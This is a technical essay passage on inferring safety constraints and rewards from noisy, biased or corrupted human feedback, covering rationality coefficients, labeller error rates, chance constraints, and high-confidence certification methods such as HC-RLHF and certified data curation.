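For comparisons, the usual noise model has one number that can be wrong in this way. The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably a person picks the better option. If option A is worth r_A and option B is worth r_B, then

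$$P(A\text{ chosen})=F\big(\beta\,(r_A-r_B)\big).$$

At β = 0, the person chooses at random. If option A is better by 1 unit, they pick it 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% when β = 3. The same coefficient appears in models of demonstrations and stops.

Researchers often set β to 1 without measuring it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring it helps, concentrating on rewards rather than constraints. In their simulations, an agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares and had to learn what each colour was worth. They fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback from a simulated person about known rewards, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1, and nearly as good as the true value.

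Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone mistakenly picks an option that is worse by 2 units, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 12% under the true reward. With β = 5 the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the low side.

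That advice applies only partly to constraints. Suppose the learner compares runs with one known to have zero cost, and assumes β = 1 when the person's β is really 0.5. A run with a true cost of 3 then appears to cost 1.5, and falls within a budget of 2. Overestimating reliability is therefore dangerous here too, but underestimating it makes the learner discount warnings. An "unsafe" label from the lax labeller multiplies the odds of danger by 35, which raises a 1% probability of danger to 26%. A learner that thought the label only doubled the odds would raise it only to 2%.

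Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β still helped with demonstrations from people who neglected the distant future or who attended mainly to the most intense moment. When people had both biases, the learner lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour with the default β, 11% with a fitted β, and 5% when it knew the exact biases. Fitting β didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. With stops by short-sighted supervisors, it gave only a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. This is discouraging because stops are a natural way to teach a constraint.

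Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons for rewards the researchers had told them. The researchers deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could avoid asking for demonstrations from people who were bad at them. This result makes sense, though seven people is a small sample.

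### Can a small modelling error do serious damage?

No formula will describe people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results about rewards inferred from demonstrations, and they support opposite answers.

The first result is that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a huge error in the reward the learner infers. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward they strongly favour the actions in the data set. Those actions occupy such a tiny part of the range that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. If that reward is the true one, the learner misses the best evidence for it and may infer a completely different reward.

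Hong and colleagues regard this case as contrived, and it's hard to disagree, since the person's quirk has to match the data set. Their other result rules out such quirks by requiring that the log-probability of each action curve downwards, by at least an amount c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average divergence between the person and the model}),$$

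where the divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the person's actual ones. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

A test of this used a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad whose position the learner has to infer. Ten people played, and they tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards a program trained to imitate these players, the inferred position became steadily more accurate, with no sign of sudden failure. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test had only one unknown number and the imitation program stood in for the people.

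*Human irrationality* (2021) reports more damage from ordinary mistakes. Treating biased people as if they were only noisy badly harmed reward inference, both on random problems and in a driving simulation. But in many cases, a model with the right type of bias did much better, even when the strength of the bias was wrong. This favours modelling a short-sighted supervisor as short-sighted, even roughly, over adding more random noise.

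Comparable tests for constraints are hard to find. The nearest is the pendulum test by Xie and colleagues, where the maximum-likelihood method failed because people intervened farther from the boundary than it assumed. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) uses no human feedback, but it tests two kinds of error separately in a simulated planner. Noise in the measured distance to the constraints made the planner stop short of its goal, as if there were extra hazards. A large error in the planner's model of its own speed made it violate constraints in three of five runs, although its plans looked safe.

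A guarantee as good as Hong and colleagues' would still protect a constraint less than a reward. A small error in an inferred reward usually loses the system only a little reward. But if the inferred minimum distance is 5 centimetres too short and the quickest route runs along that limit, the robot breaks the true limit on every trip.

### Testing the labeller

The most direct remedy is to ask questions with known answers. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 calibration answers to estimate β to within about 0.05 on average, but those answers came from simulated people who fitted the model exactly. They acknowledge that it may be difficult to get real people to adopt a reward that isn't their own. Calibration seems easier for constraints, because a designer can use clips whose safety is already known.

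But small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about m. If a labeller misses 2 of 20 clips known to be unsafe, then with a flat prior, m could plausibly be anything from 3% to 30%. The most probable limit in the four-label example changes when m crosses 15%, so this test can't determine which limit is most probable. Even 20 misses in 200 clips would leave a range of about 7% to 15%.

The learner should at least account for this uncertainty in its conclusion. If it takes m to be exactly 10% and f to be 2%, the four labels give 62% for a limit of 2 metres and 29% for 5 metres. If it averages over the values of m that the test allows, it gets 48% and 43%. The second answer better reflects the evidence and shows the designer that more testing is worthwhile. But where the labels can't identify the rates, the prior keeps influencing the answer however many labels arrive, so errors from a carelessly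 chosen prior persist.

If the known answers used to check labellers are wrong, they can distort the labellers' estimated error rates. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests and treated one as a perfect reference, although it caught only about 65% of cases. This made the other tests appear to raise many more false alarms than they did. The same would happen with clips labelled by an expert who missed many hazards. For example, an expert might miss 35% of unsafe clips and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. If half the clips are unsafe, a labeller who also misses 35% of the unsafe ones, independently of the expert, and has a false alarm rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of about 24%. Most of the apparent false alarms are hazards that the expert missed.

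Test clips are also likely to be clearer than ordinary ones, because a designer can be sure of the answer only in clear cases. They can therefore show when a labeller isn't paying attention, but they provide little information about the borderline passes where this labeller missed 60% of hazards.

Asking a labeller the same question repeatedly can reveal their error rates without an answer key. Suppose a labeller judges many clips from the same distance, three times each. The number of "unsafe" verdicts per clip is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives three independent frequencies for three unknowns: the share of unsafe clips, m and f. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify a case's error rates. For two classes, labels are informative if m + f isn't 1.

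The method assumes that the labeller's mistakes on the same clip are independent. If 20% of the clips are unsafe, and the labeller always notices half of the hazards and never the other half, then 10% of the clips get three "unsafe" verdicts and 90% get three "safe" ones. The learner then estimates that 10% of the clips are unsafe and that the labeller makes no mistakes, when the labeller actually misses half of the unsafe clips. Similarly, *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that for images with several labels each, three noisy labels aren't enough if two of them remain dependent once the third one's true value is known.

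### Checking the model against the labels

A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to generate simulated labels and compares them with the real ones. In the example with 400 labels, the learner assigned 85% probability to a limit of 1 metre. That model predicts about 17 "unsafe" labels among the 100 passes between 1 and 1.3 metres, but there were actually 40. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the designer can tell that the assumption of constant rates is wrong by using the same labels that made the learner overconfident. With only 40 labels in total, the model predicts 1.7 "unsafe" labels in that range and the real number is 4, which is weak evidence against the model.

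The designer has to check the right quantity. The same model closely reproduces the total number of "unsafe" labels, so a check on the total would not reveal the problem. Even after finding the gap, the designer still would not know what to change, because either more false alarms just beyond 1 metre or more misses just inside 1.3 metres could explain it.

Checks for labellers who share mistakes can identify the wrong people. Okkaoglu and colleagues compared the correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation their model predicted. The comparison detected some problem in 74% of the data sets, but it identified the pair that shared mistakes only 12% of the time. In 65% of cases it picked the two unrelated tests. The model had probably attributed the shared mistakes to accuracy, which left the agreement between the other two tests unexplained.

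Even this check isn't possible with three labellers, because the model has as many unknowns as there are frequencies to fit. Four labellers give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test the model with. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors from the start, even when nobody is sure they exist, because doing so makes the estimates only slightly less precise. Their version of the model gives each patient a hidden number that makes the disease easier or harder for several tests to detect. In labelling, this number would describe how hard each clip is to judge.

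A program can also report that none of its possible constraints fits. Xie and colleagues prove that if the weights a person would accept lie outside the initial range, the set of weights their method still considers possible shrinks to nothing at the edge of that range, so their program checks whether its final estimate is near an edge. In a pendulum simulation, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but they limited both to between −1 and 0.8. The estimates moved towards the edge, and the program stopped after seven corrections.

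This test detects a range that is too narrow if corrections point the right way on average. It may not detect a missing feature. If safety depends on a loose cable and none of the features describes cables, no weights inside or outside the range are right. Corrections can then contradict one another and shrink the set to nothing in the middle of the range, where the program doesn't detect the failure.

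### Allowing for a limited number of arbitrary errors

Instead of modelling mistakes, a designer can assume only that there are at most C of them. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary see each comparison and decide whether to flip it. Their learner compares every run with the same reference run and tries to improve its worst outcomes, measured by the average reward in the worst share α of runs. Over K runs, its total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than

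$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features in the reward, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choices.

The learner limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, where a flipped answer could change the estimate most. It sets each weight before it receives the answer, so an adversary can't use the answer to increase that weight. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted learner had a smaller total shortfall than a version without weights.

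The first term in the bound limits the shortfall from learning from honest comparisons, and the second limits the shortfall added by flips. Ignoring constants, the second term is larger once the number of flips, C, exceeds √(αK). With K = 10,000 runs and α = 0.05 (the worst 5% of outcomes), this happens at about 22 flips. If a fixed share of answers is wrong, as with most labellers, C grows in proportion to K, and the bound on the average shortfall per run does not approach zero as K grows.

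The learner also needs an upper limit on C in advance, so somebody has to supply another error rate. Apart from the flips, the comparisons must still follow a known curve and a reward made up of known features. The result covers a few errors of any kind, including biased ones, but a labeller who regularly overlooks one hazard would soon reach the limit. The result also concerns only rewards and does not guarantee that the system stays within a separate cost budget.

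## How can a system act safely on an uncertain boundary?

A posterior gives every possible limit a probability, but a robot can keep only one distance at a time. In the flip model example, with four labels and an assumed error rate of 10%, the most probable limit was 2 metres. But a robot that keeps 2 metres away has a 17% chance of being too close, because the true limit may be 3, 4 or 5 metres.

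### Choosing how sure to be

A distance is safe if it is at least as large as the true limit. The probability that a distance is safe is the sum of the probabilities of all possible limits up to and including that distance.

| Distance kept | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 8.3% |
| 2 m | 82.6% |
| 3 m | 90.8% |
| 4 m | 91.7% |
| 5 m | 100% |

A chance constraint requires this probability to reach a chosen level q. At q = 90% the robot has to keep 3 metres away, and at 95% it has to keep 5. For a policy π with cost budget d, the same requirement is

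$$P\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d\ \Big|\ \text{feedback}\Big)\ \ge\ q .$$

The system then earns as much reward as it can with the policies that pass.

A 9% chance that 3 metres is too close means a 9% chance that every pass at that distance is unsafe, not that 9% of passes will be. If the true limit is 5 metres, the robot breaks it on every pass at 3 metres, and so does every other robot that learned from the same labels. Confidence in a whole set of limits also falls as the set grows. If a robot is 95% sure of each of 20 limits, and the errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of being right about all of them. To be 95% sure of the whole set, it would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

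The level q should depend on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let each metre too close cost a, and each metre of needless distance cost b. Moving slightly further away saves a if the true limit lies further out, and wastes b if it doesn't, so the best distance is the smallest one with

$$P(\theta\le x\mid\text{feedback})\ \ge\ \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Choosing a level of 90% therefore means counting a metre too close as 9 times as bad as a metre too far. At 95% it is 19 times as bad, and at 99% it is 99 times. With the posterior above, 2 metres is the best choice until this ratio reaches about 4.7, and 5 metres is best once it passes about 11. The rule changes if every breach is equally bad, however small. Moving from 3 to 5 metres then lowers the chance of a breach by 9.2 percentage points but gives up 2 metres of room, which is worthwhile if a breach is worse than losing about 22 metres of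 room.

At high confidence levels, the result depends on the improbable limits, and the noise model largely determines how improbable they are. Here are the same four labels under three assumed error rates.

| Assumed error rate | Most probable limit | Distance for 90% | Distance for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| 10% | 2 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| 20% | 2 m | 5 m | 5 m |

Changing the assumed error rate shifts the cautious limits but not the most probable one. A designer who guesses that rate and then asks for 95% confidence therefore doesn't really have 95% confidence.

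### Repeat the question or ask a new one?

The robot needs 5 metres for 95% confidence largely because of one doubtful label, the "unsafe" at 4.5 metres. More feedback might reduce this distance. The learner could show the labeller that pass again, or show a new pass close to the most probable limit, say at 2.2 metres. If every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of earlier answers, the two options compare as follows.

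| Question | Chance of answer "safe" | Distance for 95% after "safe" | Distance for 95% after "unsafe" | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m again | 83% | 3 m | 5 m | 3.3 m |
| New pass at 2.2 m | 76% | 2 m | 5 m | 2.7 m |

The new question is better here because a "safe" answer at 2.2 metres counts against limits of 3, 4 and 5 metres. But it is also harder to answer, and if the labeller is wrong 30% of the time at 2.2 metres, a "safe" answer there brings the distance down only to 3 metres, and the average becomes 3.7. In that case, repeating the easy question is a better use of the labeller's time.

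Repetition works much less well if the original mistake had a lasting cause. Suppose half of the labeller's errors come from something in the clip that misleads them every time, such as an odd camera angle. A second "unsafe" at 4.5 metres then raises the probability of a 5-metre limit from 8.3% to only 14%, and a third or fourth doesn't raise it any further. If errors were independent, the second "unsafe" alone would raise it to 45%. If the labeller instead changes their answer to "safe", the probability falls to about 1%, just as it would with independent errors. Repeating a question is therefore a reasonable way to catch slips, but if the answer stays the same, the learner should look for different evidence, such as a new clip, another camera or a tape measure. A second labeller watching the same clip may well make the same mistake.

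Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, study when an AI model that makes yes/no decisions should ask a person. They split the model's expected error into four parts: ambiguity in the case itself, uncertainty that labels on similar cases would reduce, systematic bias relative to people's verdicts, and error that remains because the learned model is imperfect. Their program hands a case to a person when its confidence is too low. It also asks about some cases mainly because the answers would help with later ones. If the model misjudges a pedestrian at one junction, the person's answer also corrects its estimates at similar junctions. On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, the program needed 25 to 81% fewer human answers than the methods they compared it with.

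However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the labeller is always right. They correct only the model's bias, so a labeller who regularly overlooks a hazard would train the model to miss it too.

### A margin for bad luck in the sample

A designer can test a finished system and accept it only if it passes by a margin, rather than choosing a cautious limit in advance. Zhou and Wang (2026) showed why the margin matters in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, where they tested detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images. When they chose a threshold that just met the allowed error rate on 200 test cases, the true error rate was above the allowed rate in 49 to 73% of synthetic trials. Two methods with a proper statistical margin never exceeded the allowed rate in their tests, as long as the test cases resembled the later ones.

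*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds such a margin to Safe RLHF. The method, HC-RLHF, first trains a language model under a deliberately strict version of the cost constraint. It then measures the learned cost of the model's answers to n prompts that it kept out of training, and computes

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where C̄ is the average cost, s the standard deviation and t a number from a standard statistical table, about 1.28 when δ is 10% and n is large. If U is at most zero, the program returns the model. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found". The chance that it returns a model whose average learned cost is really above zero is then at most δ, provided that the sample average is close to normally distributed and later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

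In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe by this measure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but only a weak test of it. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one.

The researchers also ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF with five cost limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each setting was run only once. An AI judge rated HC-RLHF's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 new prompts and less harmless on 29. This result is encouraging, but the difference could still be due to chance.

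The larger problem is that the guarantee allows for the luck of drawing 4,000 test prompts but assumes the cost model is correct. Suppose labellers overlooked one kind of harmful advice, which makes up 10% of answers. The cost model gives both these answers and the rest an average cost of −0.3, but the true cost of the harmful advice is 5, so the true overall average is +0.23. With 4,000 test answers and a standard deviation of 2, the margin for sampling error is only 0.04, so the language model passes easily.

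HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every learned cost would turn an average of −0.3 into 0.7 and make the same language model fail the test.

### Certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) start with a fixed set of recorded runs, some of which exceeded their safety limit, and try to select a safer subset for a robot to imitate. They keep the labels that test the system separate from the comparisons that train it.

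1. A labeller compares 1,000 pairs of short segments and says which of each pair is safer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a safety score for every state.
2. The program scores each run by averaging the scores of its states.
3. The labeller looks at 200 runs drawn at random and says whether each one went over budget.
4. The program tests the top 15% of runs by score, then the top 20%, and so on down to the top 70%. It stops as soon as a selection fails, and certifies the last one that passed.
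5. The robot learns to imitate the selected runs.

A selection passes if its labels would be improbable (δ = 10% or less) in a selection with more than α = 25% unsafe runs. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the program certifies a selection with more than }\alpha\text{ unsafe runs})\le\delta .$$

Testing up to 12 selections doesn't increase the risk of a false certificate, because the order is fixed. To issue one, the program must pass the first selection that contains too many unsafe runs, and any such selection passes at most 10% of the time.

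If even the top 15% fails, the program certifies nothing. It instead uses a selection of roughly the size that appears safe based on the 200 labels, and reports that it has no certificate.

With 200 labels, a system can't certify a target much stricter than 25% unsafe runs. Only about 30 of the labels fall in the top 15%, and to certify that selection, the labeller can mark at most four of the 30 unsafe. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which covers certificates for software that checks a safety step in surgery, gives a simple limit on what n labels can prove. If none of them is "unsafe", the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, the smallest possible, where α is the target rate of unsafe runs. With 30 labels and a target of 5%, that is about 21%, so even 30 safe runs out of 30 wouldn't be enough. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, the program never certified at 5%, and almost never at 10%.

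The experiments used 15 simulated tasks, with a script as the labeller. Robots that imitated the program's selection of runs stayed within budget on 12 tasks, while robots that imitated every recorded run did so on only two. Robots that imitated all the truly safe runs also managed 12, but that method needs a label on every run. The program certified its selection on only four tasks, so most of its successes came without a certificate. The comparisons added little, since a classifier trained directly on the 200 labels kept 11 tasks within budget, although those labels could not then also serve as an independent test.

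Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw of 200 labelled runs thousands of times to find out how often the program certifies a selection. A certificate is false here if more than 25% of the runs in the selection are unsafe.

| Task | Draws that led to a certificate | Share of those certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
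| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | practically all |
| Hopper | 0% | none issued |

The guarantee holds on every task, because false certificates came up in fewer than 10% of all draws. But that rate includes draws that gave no certificate. When a certificate is issued on PointGoal2, it is almost certainly false, because even the safest selection there has too many unsafe runs and can pass only on a lucky draw. More labels would help on PointGoal1, where 360 should give a certificate 90% of the time, but no number of labels would help on Hopper, because every selection the program considers is more than 25% unsafe.

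### Which wrong labels break the certificate?

Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30% of the comparisons. The share of safe runs in the selections fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on a swimming task, but the highest rate of false certificates was 10%, reached only on PointGoal1 with 30% of comparisons reversed. With a simulated labeller who erred mostly on close comparisons, the highest rate was 8%.

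The certificate remains valid even when the comparisons are bad, because they only determine which runs the program proposes, and the proof assumes nothing about the quality of the scores. Bad comparisons rank more unsafe runs near the top, but the 200 separate labels identify these runs, so the program refuses more often.

The certificate depends on those 200 labels being right. If labellers miss 30% of the runs that went over budget and raise no false alarms, a selection in which they would mark 25% of runs unsafe actually contains 0.25/0.70, or about 36%, unsafe runs. With false alarms as well, the earlier formula for the measured violation rate puts the true limit at (α − f)/(1 − m − f). This is 34% for the lax labeller, with m = 0.30 and f = 0.02, and 7% for the nervous labeller, with m = 0.05 and f = 0.20. A selection certified using the nervous labeller's labels would therefore be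 safer than the certificate states, but selections would rarely pass. With 30 labels, even a selection with no unsafe runs would pass only about a quarter of the time.

Misses also make false certificates much more common. A selection with 26% unsafe runs is just over the target, and it would pass about 8% of the time with 30 correct labels. If labellers miss 30% of the unsafe runs, it would pass about 34% of the time. Collecting more labels doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the share of runs that labellers call unsafe.

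A designer who knows that m is at most 30% can lower the target to 17.5%, which keeps the true share below 25%. The system then refuses more often, because at most two of 30 labels can be "unsafe" instead of four. For a related kind of guarantee, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) derives a correction for wrong labels in the test set, and finds that its allowance for small samples works when errors are spread evenly over the classes, but not for all error patterns.

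Even a well-measured m may be too low for the runs the program selects, which are those that looked safe in the comparisons. If the same people make the comparisons and label the 200 runs, a hazard they tend to overlook will be more common among the selected runs, and they will overlook it again during labelling. With a miss rate of 60% among the selected runs, a certified 25% could mean 62.5%. The flip test couldn't reveal this, because it combined wrong comparisons with perfect labels. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) warns of a similar distortion in measuring the risks of image generators, because an automatic judge may err more on some kinds of content than on others.

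### Safe data, unsafe policy

The certificate describes the runs that the robot imitates, and a policy can behave worse than the runs it was trained on. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, yet the imitating robot's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. A larger selection reduced the average cost to 14.6, so the first selection was probably too small to learn from. On two other tasks, robots went over budget even when they imitated only truly safe runs.

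The effect of the remaining unsafe runs depends on the learner. An imitator mostly copies common behaviour, so a minority of unsafe runs has limited influence. A method that aims for high reward may favour those runs, much as an optimiser exploits missed hazards. Haroon and Fleming trained such a method, the Constrained Decision Transformer, on selections from the four certified tasks, and it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. When they loosened the target from 25% to 40%, it went over budget on every navigation task for at least one selection, while the plain imitator stayed within budget for 22 of 24 selections. If a labeller's misses raised 25% to 36%, the data would be most of the way to that looser target.

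A designer can also run the trained policy and count how often it goes over budget. Pooling all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming found with 90% confidence that their robots went over budget in at most 22.4% of runs, compared with 62.7% for robots that imitated everything. With 2,000 new runs of each policy and the numerical cost of each run, they could certify that the average cost was within budget on ten of the 15 tasks. These tests account for any difference between the training data and the policy's behavior, but the robot has to act before anyone knows whether it is safe. That is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a corridor full of people. The tests also rely on correct labels. If people judged the runs and missed 30% of those over budget, the 22.4% limit would rise to 32%.
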